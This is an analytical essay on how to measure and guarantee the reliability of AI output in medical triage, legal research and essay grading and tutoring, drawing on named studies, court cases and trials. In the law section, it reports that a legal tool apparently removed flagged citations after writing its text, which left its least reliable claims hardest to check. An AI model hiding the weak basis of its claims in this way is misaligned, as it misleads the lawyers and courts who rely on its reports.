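In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT for questions about health. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it on 9–11 January for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They logged the underlying model as GPT-5-mini with thinking. They wrote 30 scenarios, each with and without objective data such as laboratory results, and varied the patient's race, gender and access to care, and whether the message included a remark that might bias the judgment. This produced 960 responses. In each, the chatbot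 had to choose one of four levels of urgency: monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24–48 hours, or going to the emergency department. Three physicians set the correct answers, accepting either of two adjacent levels in borderline cases.

The best-known result is that the chatbot recommended too little urgency in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies, or 51.6%. Those responses covered only two scenarios. The chatbot made this error in 28 of 32 responses about an asthma attack and 5 of 32 about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. In four further scenarios with unmistakable signs (a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta), it chose the emergency department all 128 times. Across all six scenarios, the error rate is 17%. Neither figure is an estimate of how often the chatbot misses emergencies in general, because 32 versions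 of one asthma attack provide much less information than 32 different emergencies.

In one wrong answer about ketoacidosis, the chatbot identified the condition as probably early or mild but still recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours. Other responses warned that the condition could get worse but made the same recommendation. A filter for false claims might have deleted nothing, because the mistake was in the recommendation. The asthma patient had a raised carbon dioxide level and a low peak flow, which together suggest that breathing is about to fail, but the chatbot treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

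For cases that people could monitor at home, the chatbot recommended too much urgency in 65% of responses. The figure was 95% without objective data and 34% with it. Some of this caution may be sensible when the message contains less information, so the 95% isn't clearly a failure. The results are harder to excuse for a scenario about a person with suicidal thoughts who had identified a method. The chatbot displayed its crisis message in all 16 versions without laboratory results and vital signs, but in none of the 16 versions that included them.

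### How the format changes the result

The test prompt instructed the chatbot to use only the information in the message, pick one letter and ask no questions. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, argue that these instructions caused much of the failure. They tested five newer or larger models on 17 scenarios. Accuracy rose from 63.6% with similar instructions to 70.1% with messages like those a patient might type. They also gave each model the same asthma case 25 times in each of two formats and counted how often it recommended emergency care.

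| Model | Had to choose a letter | Answered in its own words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

This is strong evidence that the format can produce errors in this case, but weaker evidence that chatbots are safe, since three in ten answers were wrong even in the natural format. Language models wrote the scenarios under one researcher's direction, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 classified the free-text answers, including their own. The researchers couldn't test ChatGPT Health because it wasn't available in their region.

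The original prompts gave more mixed results. Given 16 versions of each emergency, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care every time, while Claude Opus 4.6 chose it only 7 times for asthma and 9 times for ketoacidosis. Removing the instructions helped some models and made others worse. Fraile Navarro and colleagues are right that 51.6% isn't a stable estimate of how the product behaves, but their results also count against any guarantee based on exam-style examples. If changing the format can move a model from 0% to 100% on the same facts, we can't use labelled answers in one format to set a cutoff for another.

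A free-text answer also leaves the patient to turn several paragraphs into one decision, and neither experiment tested whether patients can do that.

### What people do with the answers

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,298 people in the UK between August and October 2024. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use anything they would normally use at home. Each participant imagined being the patient in one or two of ten medical scenarios. They chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

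The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Right course of action, given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group. They chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group. The models named a relevant condition about a fifth to a third less often when a participant described the case than when they were given the full scenario. Participants' final answers included a relevant condition only about half as often as the models had named one in conversation. Command R+ did worst with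 the full scenario but best in conversation, although the margins of error overlap.

The researchers read 30 of the conversations. In 16, the first message left out information the model needed, and only 7 of those participants added symptoms later. The models also suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and participants had to choose among them. Only 34% of the suggestions were correct, and participants' final choices were hardly better, at 39%. Two participants described a bleed on the brain in very similar words, but one reply advised lying down in a dark room and the other advised emergency care. Repeating or paraphrasing a question can detect this kind of instability, but a patient has usually acted on the first reply.

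Bean and colleagues tried replacing the participants with language models that played the patient. These simulated patients chose the right action 57.3% of the time, and their results for a scenario only weakly predicted how real people did. If a hospital generated labelled examples this way, they would not be exchangeable with its real patients' cases.

All three models are now old, and the participants were healthy people playing a part. Newer models might ask better questions and give clearer advice. Bean and colleagues expect them to score higher on medical tests but say it is unclear whether users would benefit. The results of Fraile Navarro and colleagues don't show whether they would, because no patients took part. The experiment by Bean and colleagues shows that a guarantee about the model's reply to a complete case can be true while most users make the wrong decision.

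### Measurements that look like facts

Chatbots receive some of their information from devices. Users can connect wearables to ChatGPT Health, according to Mount Sinai, the New York health system. A smartwatch estimates heart rhythm by shining light into the skin, and the estimate is sometimes wrong. An electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity, is more reliable.

In *When Derived Measurements Mislead*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (July 2026) selected 300 recordings from 44 hospital patients in which a light sensor indicated a regular heart rhythm but a simultaneous ECG showed an irregular one. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the sensor's reading without the ECG, and it accepted the reading all 300 times.

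The 100% doesn't estimate how often this would happen in practice, because the researchers chose only recordings with an error, and nothing in the text indicated one. It is more worrying that the model kept 55.2% of its errors when the researchers gave it a separate program's estimate, based on the light signal, of whether each reading was reliable. It corrected the other 44.8%. Some of the uncorrected errors may be due to the program, which sometimes rates a bad reading as reliable. When the model received the estimate for a different patient instead, it still corrected 18.7% of the errors, so part of the improvement was general caution.

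The model also made the opposite mistake. In 297 recordings where the sensor and the ECG both showed a regular rhythm, it accepted the reading when the patient's history was unremarkable. After the researchers added a history of severe rhythm problems, it rejected all 297 readings. The reliability estimate corrected 96.2% of these errors.

The same thing could happen to the patient with chest pain if her watch wrongly showed a regular heartbeat. A proof based on that reading would be valid but useless, and ten replies based on it could all agree. Only a label from outside the conversation, such as an ECG result, could reveal the error.

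### A trial with clinicians

Clinicians might be better than patients at giving a model the right facts and spotting bad advice. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested this in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi between April and July 2025 (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without GPT-4o, which read the officer's notes during the visit and commented on the diagnosis and treatment. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care.

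The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the model and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore can't distinguish a modest benefit from no benefit. The researchers attributed none of the 33 deaths and hospital admissions to the model, but said the trial was too small to detect rare harms. The trial excluded patients who needed immediate emergency care, so it is poor evidence about triage.

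Officers who used the model wrote better notes, and reviewers had about 70% higher odds of rating their recorded diagnoses and treatment plans as appropriate. Korom and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support*, earlier found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with an almost identical tool in the same network. A hospital would conclude that the model works if it used expert reviews as its ground truth, but couldn't tell if it used patients' recovery. The model comments on the notes, so it may improve them more than it improves the care.

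The experts also reviewed 1,000 cases in which the model had raised its most serious alert. They considered its advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 cases and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the officers' response unjustified in 716 cases, so even professionals often failed to use good advice well.

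GPT-4o is two generations behind current commercial models, and these clinics already had regular audits and feedback. A newer model in a weaker clinic might help more.

### Using outcomes as labels

Medicine has an advantage over many fields because later events often show whether the advice was right. A hospital can find out whether a patient who stayed at home had a heart attack that weekend. The answer doesn't depend on experts agreeing, and it remains correct when a guideline changes, although a new treatment may change how much harm a delay does.

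The hospital can label whether the patient ended up in the right place, rather than whether the chatbot's reply was right. That outcome also depends on what the patient typed, left out and understood. Conformal prediction and multicalibration work with either label. With the patient's outcome as the label, the guarantee would cover the failures in the Oxford experiment, but the chatbot would probably have to send far more people to a doctor to meet it.

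Collecting such labels is difficult. People who stay at home and recover usually don't get the tests that hospital patients get, and someone who dies at home can't report the outcome. The Kenyan researchers lost touch with 90 patients, nearly half as many as the 196 who had a treatment failure. Measuring rare harms also requires many patients. Following 62 people without finding an emergency supports an upper limit of 4.8% on the emergency rate, but lowering that limit to 0.1% requires following about 3,000 people without finding one. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would have required more than 100,000 patients.

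The hospital would also have to tell people to stay at home before it knew that the advice was safe. It could avoid this by having a doctor see everyone and recording the chatbot's advice without sharing it. The hospital could then compare the advice with patients' outcomes without putting them at risk, but it wouldn't learn how patients would have understood the advice or whether they would have followed it.

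## Law: citations and legal interpretation

Lawyers can check some of a model's output before anyone relies on it. If a brief cites a case, a database of court decisions will usually show whether the case exists. It is harder to tell whether the case supports the argument or what a statute means, because competent lawyers can disagree about the same text. A disputed reading may have no ground truth until a court rules on it, and a higher court can still reverse that ruling.

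### Twenty citations in one brief

Suppose a brief contains 20 citations supplied by a model, each correct with probability 0.99. If the errors are independent, all 20 are correct with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 0.818, so there is about an 18% chance that at least one is false. For a 95% chance that all 20 are correct, each must be correct with probability *r*, where *r*²⁰ = 0.95. This gives *r* ≈ 0.9974, or about one error in 390 citations.

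| Citations in the brief | Chance of at least one false citation at 99% each | Reliability each needs for a 95% guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 98.98% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 99.74% |
| 60 | 45.3% | 99.91% |

If citation errors aren't independent, the chance that the 20-citation brief contains at least one could be between 1%, if all the errors fall in the same few briefs, and 20%, if no brief contains two. A lawyer who doesn't know how errors cluster can keep that chance to at most 5% by requiring 99.75% accuracy for each citation, since 20 risks of 0.25% add up to 5%.

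Real errors cluster. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes a trademark case in New York in which a judge found that 14 of the 60 cases cited in one brief didn't exist. If each citation independently had a 1% chance of being wrong, that would happen in about one brief in a quadrillion. So this lawyer's way of finding cases was far less than 99% reliable, whatever the average was for other users.

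The figure for the whole brief matters because citing even one fake case can justify penalizing a lawyer. Reason's *Lawyers Citing Nonexistent Cases Ordered to Pay Opponents' Attorney Fees, Double Costs* (2026) reports that the Sixth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, held this in *Whiting v. City of Athens*.

A lawyer can avoid citing invented cases by looking up all 20 citations, without needing a model that is 99.7% reliable. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools for this from the Free Law Project. If the name, court and date all match, the case exists. A failed search is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because most US decisions come from state trial courts and never reach Westlaw or Lexis, the main commercial databases (Reason, *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions*, 2026).

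### A brief with no invented cases

Looking up the citations discussed in the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) would have revealed nothing wrong with them. John Farris pleaded guilty in a drug-trafficking case and appealed a sentencing enhancement for his leadership role. A member of his court-appointed lawyer's staff uploaded documents to CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI system, which drafted the main brief. The lawyer worked on the draft for six hours and filed it. The judges first became suspicious because the file was called "CoCounsel Skill Results", and they then checked three quotations.

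| Source cited (all real) | Claim in the brief | What the judges found |
|---|---|---|
| Commentary on the sentencing guidelines | It states that presence or knowledge alone doesn't make someone a participant | The quoted sentence isn't there |
| *United States v. Washington* | The court reversed an enhancement on similar facts | The court upheld it, and the quotation is invented |
| *United States v. Anthony* | The court found no evidence that the defendant directed anyone | The defendant conceded that he did, and the quotation is invented |

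A program could have caught all three quotations by searching the sources for the exact words, but that check is easy to defeat, even by accident. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute in which a lawyer admitted using an AI tool without verifying its citations. The lawyer's corrected brief removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases.

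Checking a description of a case means reading the case and knowing how much authority it has. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a real source may fail to support a claim because of its jurisdiction, date or status, or the stage of the proceedings. (Here "warrant" refers to the link between a claim and its legal authority, not the stability that a reliance certificate tests.) A program can check some of these conditions, such as the date. But the two sides in a case often disagree about whether the reasoning in an earlier case extends to slightly different facts.

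### The duty to verify

The judges in *Farris* held that a lawyer must verify both the citations and the propositions in a brief, whatever tools he uses. The cited authorities were real, but the judges did not accept that as an excuse. They refused to pay the lawyer for the appeal, referred him for possible discipline and replaced him, which delayed his client's case.

Other courts have stated the same duty but enforced it differently. In the New York trademark case, the judge entered judgment against the client after the lawyer had filed false citations three times. In October 2026 a judge in Brooklyn found that a lawyer had broken the rules by citing one invented case, but she imposed no penalty. Greenberg Traurig's *When Using AI Isn't An Excuse* (2026) quotes her as requiring lawyers to "read, and thereby confirm the existence and validity of" their authorities. The State Bar of California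 has proposed adding a verification duty to its rule on candour, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026).

None of these courts made the duty to check citations depend on the tool's error rate. Under their rulings, a lawyer would have to read the cases even if his tool were right 99.99% of the time, though a reliabilist might say he was justified in trusting it. Having a model review the brief doesn't meet the duty either. The lawyer in the trademark case had put his brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that a Louisiana lawyer learned from his clerk that a draft contained fabricated quotations, asked Claude to correct them, and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven fabricated or misrepresented quotations.

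### What a list of court cases can show

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of such decisions. In October 2026 it listed 2,203 matters, 1,264 of them from 2026, according to *Commit or Abstain?*. About two thirds are from the United States (1,492 of the 2,184 listed on 10 October, according to Vaquill AI, 2026). The database generally includes only decisions in which the court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, but Charlotin says in *AI Hallucination Cases* that he makes exceptions for some decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

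The database shows what kinds of error reach the courts and how judges respond. It also gives a rough minimum for the number of errors, but the true number is probably much higher. Reason notes that many hallucinations go unnoticed, that judges don't mention all those they notice, and that Charlotin can't easily find decisions by state trial courts.

The list can't show how often AI-assisted briefs contain false citations, because nobody knows how many such briefs people file. The listed cases would be 2.2% of 100,000 briefs but 0.02% of 10 million. The increase in 2026 could come from wider use of AI, closer checking by judges or more people sending cases to Charlotin. Specialised legal tools may be more reliable than ordinary chatbots, as the Straits Times article says the data suggest, but they could also appear in fewer listed cases because fewer people use them or because their users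 check more carefully.

The mix of errors is also unrepresentative. Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026) gives rough totals of 1,500 cases with fabricated case law, 750 with misrepresented case law and just over 30 with outdated advice. The source is a news site, but the pattern is what we would expect if judges notice a nonexistent case more easily than an overruled one.

### Testing commercial research tools

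To estimate an error rate, someone has to choose the questions and mark every answer. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) did this for three commercial products in the spring of 2024. The products use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches for relevant documents and gives them to the language model with the question. This should help with obscure citations, since the model no longer has to produce them from its training alone.

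The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they couldn't later pick the ones that made the tools look bad. Of these, 80 were general research questions, 70 concerned a particular jurisdiction or a change in the law, 30 asked for simple facts and 22 contained a false premise. People with legal expertise marked each answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal. For correct answers, they also marked whether the sources supported the answer, failed to support it or were missing.

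An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. It counted as incomplete if the tool refused to answer or gave no source for its main claims. The last column below is calculated from the other figures and leaves out the incomplete answers.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
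| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Across all questions, Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI, but only because it answered so few of them. All three legal research tools tested hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without a database.

Answer length explains part of the difference in failure rates between Lexis and Westlaw. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis, and a single false statement was enough to fail an answer. If Lexis had written 350-word answers with the same error rate per word, about 31% of its complete answers would have failed, still well below Westlaw's 44%.

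Most of the published examples involve real cases. Westlaw's product reported the opposite of what the Supreme Court held in *Robers v. United States*. When asked about the notable opinions of a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, Lexis+ AI offered a real case by another judge. Marking such answers takes judgment. A fourth person independently marked 48 of the answers and agreed with the original label on 85.4% of them, so about one label in seven was disputed. A conformal guarantee based on these labels would hold only for one marker's view of the law.

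### The vendors' replies

LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" citations. After the study, LexisNexis said it promised only that the linked citations were real, not that the answers were perfect. The answer about Judge Wilgarten was wrong but met that standard.

Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, first objected that the researchers had used Ask Practical Law AI for a purpose it wasn't designed for, according to Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*. The company had refused three requests for access to the more suitable product, and provided it only after the first results came out. The researchers then found that this product hallucinated on a third of their questions. Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy, and that the study included types of questions its customers rarely ask.

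Both figures could be correct, because accuracy depends on the questions as well as the product. But the company didn't publish its questions or answers with its figure, so outsiders can't check it. Magesh and colleagues also found high hallucination rates on general research questions, including some from bar exam courses, so unusual questions can't be the whole explanation.

### Newer products and models

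The tests are now more than two years old. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* notes that they predate Lexis's Protégé and Westlaw's CoCounsel, both released in 2025. *Farris* shows that CoCounsel can still produce the same kinds of error, but one brief isn't enough to estimate how often. Newer general models aren't clearly safer. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which citation errors didn't fall consistently, and GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

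Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, tested commercial tools that compare the statutes of all 50 US states. They used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, such as whether a state lets unemployed people start a business while receiving benefits. The answer key came from lawyers at the US Department of Labor. Westlaw's tool got 58% of the answers right and Lexis's got 64%, compared with about 50% for random guessing. When Westlaw's tool reported that a state had a law, it was wrong half the time, whereas Lexis's tool missed 71% of the laws in the key.

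A research system called STARA, which some of the same researchers helped build, scored 83%. The researchers found that many of its apparent errors came from gaps in the government's list. On the question about starting a business, STARA had found five states that the lawyers missed. Correcting the list raised its score to 92%. The researchers didn't make the same corrections for the commercial products, so comparing 92% with 58% or 64% would be unfair. Westlaw's tool also accepts only 300 characters per question, so they had to cut the background information they gave it.

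To confirm that a state has no law on a subject, someone has to read everything that might contain one, whereas a lookup can confirm that a law exists. The Department of Labor's lawyers spend more than six months a year on their survey of state laws and have still missed some. A lawyer who asks a tool whether any precedent goes against his client has the same problem. Even if all 20 citations in his brief are correct, the brief may omit a case that defeats his argument.

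### What a word in a statute means

Some judges have asked language models what words mean. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes how Judge Kevin Newsom used ChatGPT to test the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" and "physically restrained". It points out that this assumes that there is one correct answer and that the model can supply it. According to the paper, most critics have challenged only the second assumption.

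A standard example is whether an ambulance counts as a "vehicle" under a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Suppose 60 of 100 ordinary readers think it does. A model that always answers "yes" matches the majority but leaves out the view of the other 40, which the opposing lawyer will probably argue. A model that reports 60% describes the readers correctly, but the judge still has to decide whether the ban applies, and may give more weight to the rule's purpose than to a majority of readers.

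Models are also poor at predicting what ordinary readers think. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) compared models' judgments about ordinary meaning with those of native speakers, with each question worded in several ways. The models' answers varied with the wording and across model families and sizes. Some models' judgments correlated with people's, but only for some wordings. Using the models' probabilities instead of their written answers didn't solve the problem.

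If a model answers "yes" to one wording of a legal question and "no" to another that means the same thing, the two answers can't both be right, which is good evidence against relying on either one alone. A consistent answer would be only weak evidence that the model is right, since the court might adopt the minority's reading. Proof checking can't determine which reading is right either, because anyone who translates a ban on vehicles into logic must first decide whether "vehicle" includes ambulances.

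### Precedents that courts overrule

A single court decision can invalidate labels behind a statistical guarantee. Suppose a law firm labels 1,000 answers and finds 950 correct, but 40 of those depend on a precedent that a court later overrules. Accuracy on the 1,000 answers then falls from 95% to 91%. For a lawyer who works only in the affected field, it could fall almost to zero.

Software that flags overruled cases helps, but it can miss outdated law in an answer because it checks the cited case, not the claim. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about the standard for abortion restrictions. It gave the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. It linked to a different case that described *Casey*, and Lexis marked that case as good law because no court had overruled it. Westlaw's product sometimes stated a rule from an overruled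 case without citing anything. The researchers suspect that it removed flagged citations after writing the text, which would make the least reliable claims the hardest to check.

### Questions chosen to win

Lawyers ask for authority that supports their client, even where none exists, so their questions aren't random, and exchangeability fails for this reason too. In a footnote to *Whiting*, the judges observed that AI systems are more likely to invent a case when little or no real authority fits the request (Mondaq, *6th Circuit Court Of Appeals Issues Six-Figure Sanctions For Three AI-Hallucinated Appeals*).

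Suppose a tool's citations are right 99% of the time when good authority exists and 70% of the time when it doesn't, and that 2% of the labelled questions lack good authority. The tool's average reliability is then 98.4%, which suggests a 27% chance of at least one false citation in a brief with 20. But if a lawyer with a weak case has to ask ten questions that lack good authority, the chance is about 97%. The false citations will also tend to be on the points where the argument most needs support, and the opposing lawyer has the most reason to check those points.

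Labels from decided cases have a selection problem of their own. If a firm waited for courts to rule on its readings of a statute, as a hospital waits for patients' outcomes, the labelled questions would be harder on average than the ones it usually handles, because parties often settle when the law is clear.

A lawyer can ask a model the same question in several wordings and show the court only the answer he prefers. Suppose the model interprets a statute against his client under 80% of reasonable wordings and for the client under the rest. If the lawyer tries ten wordings chosen at random, there is an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) that at least one produces the interpretation he wants. A judge who sees only that answer can't tell that the model usually gives the opposite one, so the lawyer would have to disclose every wording he tried.

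## Education: grading and tutoring

The teacher who pasted in an essay wants a grade she can defend to the student. Researchers can't check an essay's grade against a later event or a database, so they judge a grading program by how closely it matches human graders, who often disagree.

### How far graders agree

Suppose again that two teachers give the same grade to 60 of every 100 essays. Some of those matches are luck. If both teachers use five grades equally often, they would match on 20% of essays by chance. A measure called Cohen's kappa removes this luck:

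(0.60 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20) = 0.5.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With three grades, chance would produce 33% agreement, so 60% agreement would give a kappa of 0.4.

The usual measure for essay scores, quadratic-weighted kappa, accounts for how far apart the two grades are. It squares each difference, divides the average by the average expected by chance, and subtracts the result from 1. Kappa can therefore be high even when two teachers often disagree, if their grades are close. Suppose five grades are equally common, which makes the chance average 4, and two teachers disagree on 40 of 100 essays. If they are one grade apart on those 40, the average squared difference is 0.4 and kappa is 1 − 0.4/4 = 0.9. If they are two grades apart, kappa is 0.6.

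We could define the correct grade as the average that many teachers would give. Suppose each teacher's scores equal that average plus some random variation, and the scores of any two teachers have a correlation of 0.7. A program that predicted the average perfectly would have a correlation of √0.7, or about 0.84, with any one teacher. No program could do better under these assumptions, because the remaining variation in that teacher's scores is random. Since 0.84 is higher than the 0.7 between teachers, a claim that software matches human graders "better than humans do" is less impressive than it sounds.

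High agreement between teachers and a grading program doesn't prove that the grades are right. If they all give higher marks to longer essays, they will agree with each other but may all grade a short, excellent essay too low.

### Thirty essays and a pass mark

A program can give each essay an interval of scores instead of a single score. Suppose the intervals have 95% coverage, meaning that on average 95% of them contain the score the teacher would have given. In a class set of 30 essays, an average of 1.5 intervals will miss the teacher's score. If the misses are independent, the chance of at least one is 79% (1 − 0.95³⁰).

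The pass mark is 50. When an interval crosses it, the essay goes to the teacher. Otherwise, the program decides.

| Program's interval | Teacher's score | Does the interval contain it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62–74 | 68 | Yes | Passes, correctly |
| 44–56 | 47 | Yes | Goes to the teacher |
| 70–80 | 84 | No | Passes, correctly |
| 52–62 | 48 | No | Passes, wrongly |

The program can make a wrong decision only when the interval misses, so the average number of wrong decisions is at most 1.5 per class. The teacher gets this guarantee without reading every essay. But if she reads eight essays and all the misses are among the other 22, the error rate on those 22 is 6.8% rather than 5%.

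The guarantee also depends on whose scores the intervals are meant to contain. Suppose an exam board designs them to contain the average of many graders' scores. The program's errors have a standard deviation of 3 points, so each interval extends 5.9 points in either direction. If one teacher's scores vary around the average with a standard deviation of 4 points, the intervals will contain her score only about 76% of the time (assuming that both errors are independent and follow a bell curve). About 7 of the 30 intervals would miss her score.

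Conformal prediction needs at least 19 graded examples to give a useful interval with 95% coverage. A teacher who sets a new question and receives 30 essays would have to grade 19 of them before the program could give useful intervals for the other 11. The method therefore suits an exam board with thousands of scripts much better than a single teacher.

### A test on three collections of essays

Karim, Wang and Yuan (2025), in *Beyond the Score*, applied conformal prediction to essay grading. They trained small open models on three public collections of graded essays and set the cutoffs for 90% coverage. For each essay, the method returns a set of possible scores. A set with one score suggests that the model is confident, and a larger set sends the essay to a person. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

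| Collection | Possible scores | Top score matched the human one | Quadratic-weighted kappa | Coverage | Average scores per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP (school essays) | 11 | 54% | 0.80 | 91% | 2.8 |
| TOEFL11 (English test) | 3 | 77% | 0.70 | 89% | 1.3 |
| Cambridge FCE (English test) | 3 | 66% | 0.28 | 88% | 1.7 |

The model gave the wrong score on nearly half of the school essays, but the kappa was still 0.80. Most of its errors must have been small, since quadratic weights penalize small errors much less than large ones. On the Cambridge essays, the model matched the human band two times in three, but a kappa of 0.28 means its agreement was only a little better than chance.

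Karim and colleagues report coverage on the Cambridge essays of 88% for Llama and 95% for a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 3B, although they also write that coverage was within one percentage point of the target on every dataset. The Qwen sets contained an average of 2.3 of the three possible bands, so they would be of little use to an examiner.

They also claim that smaller sets on the school essays would mean nearly 20% fewer essays for people to review. This doesn't follow, because the saving depends on how many sets contain exactly one score, which they don't report. For TOEFL11, if no set was empty, an average of 1.29 bands per set means that between 15% and 29% of the essays had more than one band and needed a reviewer. The model missed the human band on 11% of all essays, and if all of those were among the unreviewed essays, as many as 15% of the unreviewed grades could be wrong. Sending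 uncertain essays to a person therefore saves a lot of work here, but the guarantee doesn't ensure that 90% of the remaining grades are right.

### Groups of students

As with rare medical questions, coverage can be good on average but worse for one group. If the intervals miss 2% of the time for 24 native English speakers and 17% of the time for the other six students, the class still averages 1.5 misses, but about two thirds of them fall on those six. If the intervals for the six students are too low when they miss, some of them will fail when they should pass, and the teacher won't see those essays.

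There is some evidence of this. *Calibrating Trustworthiness* (Coscia, Duwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Yan and colleagues that found biased evaluations of writing by non-native English speakers. Karim and colleagues say that candidates' demographics and changes of topic could weaken their guarantee in a real exam. They report coverage for each collection but not for groups within it, so we can't tell from their results whether the misses were spread evenly across groups. An exam board could check this by measuring coverage separately for each first language, if it had enough graded essays in each.

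Even equal coverage across groups wouldn't show that a program grades fairly, because coverage is measured against human grades. If the original graders marked non-native writers too harshly, a program that reproduced their scores for every group would have equal coverage and continue the bias.

### When a correct answer is the wrong response

A student working on 3*x* + 5 = 20 asks a chatbot for help, and it replies that *x* = 5. A program could prove this answer correct, but if the student copies it into her homework, she doesn't practise solving equations.

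The answering threshold can't handle this case because it assumes that a correct answer is better than no answer. Give a hint a score of 0, and suppose that a full solution scores −0.2 if it is correct, because the student skips the exercise, and −*L* if it is wrong. With probability *p* of being correct, the expected score of giving the solution is

−0.2*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*,

which is negative for every *p*. The chatbot should give the hint even if it is certain of the answer.

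Bastani, Bastani and colleagues measured this effect in a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024). PsyPost reports that the experiment ran in about fifty classrooms at a large school in Turkey in autumn 2023, over four 90-minute mathematics sessions. One group practised with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which drew on teachers' input and gave hints rather than solutions. A control group had only textbooks and notes. All the students later worked without AI.

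| Group | Grades in practice, compared with control | Later grades without AI, compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | Harm largely gone |

If the control group had averaged 30 out of 100 both times, the GPT Base group would have averaged about 44 in practice and 25 afterwards. A teacher who saw only the practice grades would have concluded that the chatbot was working well. Bastani and colleagues attribute the later drop to students using GPT-4 as a "crutch".

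The experiment shows at most that the guarded tutor avoids harm, although it is often presented as the solution. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) points out that the result isn't evidence of a learning gain over students who had no AI. The GPT Tutor group's practice grades were 127% higher than those students' grades, but a teacher could not have inferred from this how much of the improvement would last. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of withholding solutions, because the teachers' input may have improved the hints in other ways.

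### More favourable trials

The largest recent trial found that AI tools designed by instructors improved learning. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) covered 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied science and mathematics. The researchers helped instructors build the AI tools they thought their students needed, including coaches that asked questions instead of giving answers, tutors for exam practice, and role-plays with simulated clients. They randomly assigned classes to start at once or a term later, and compared how much each group's exam scores had changed since earlier years. Students typically took the exams on paper, with a proctor and no AI.

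Scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59), which would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd. Students' engagement and their ratings of the course didn't measurably change, so course evaluations alone would not have shown the tools' benefit.

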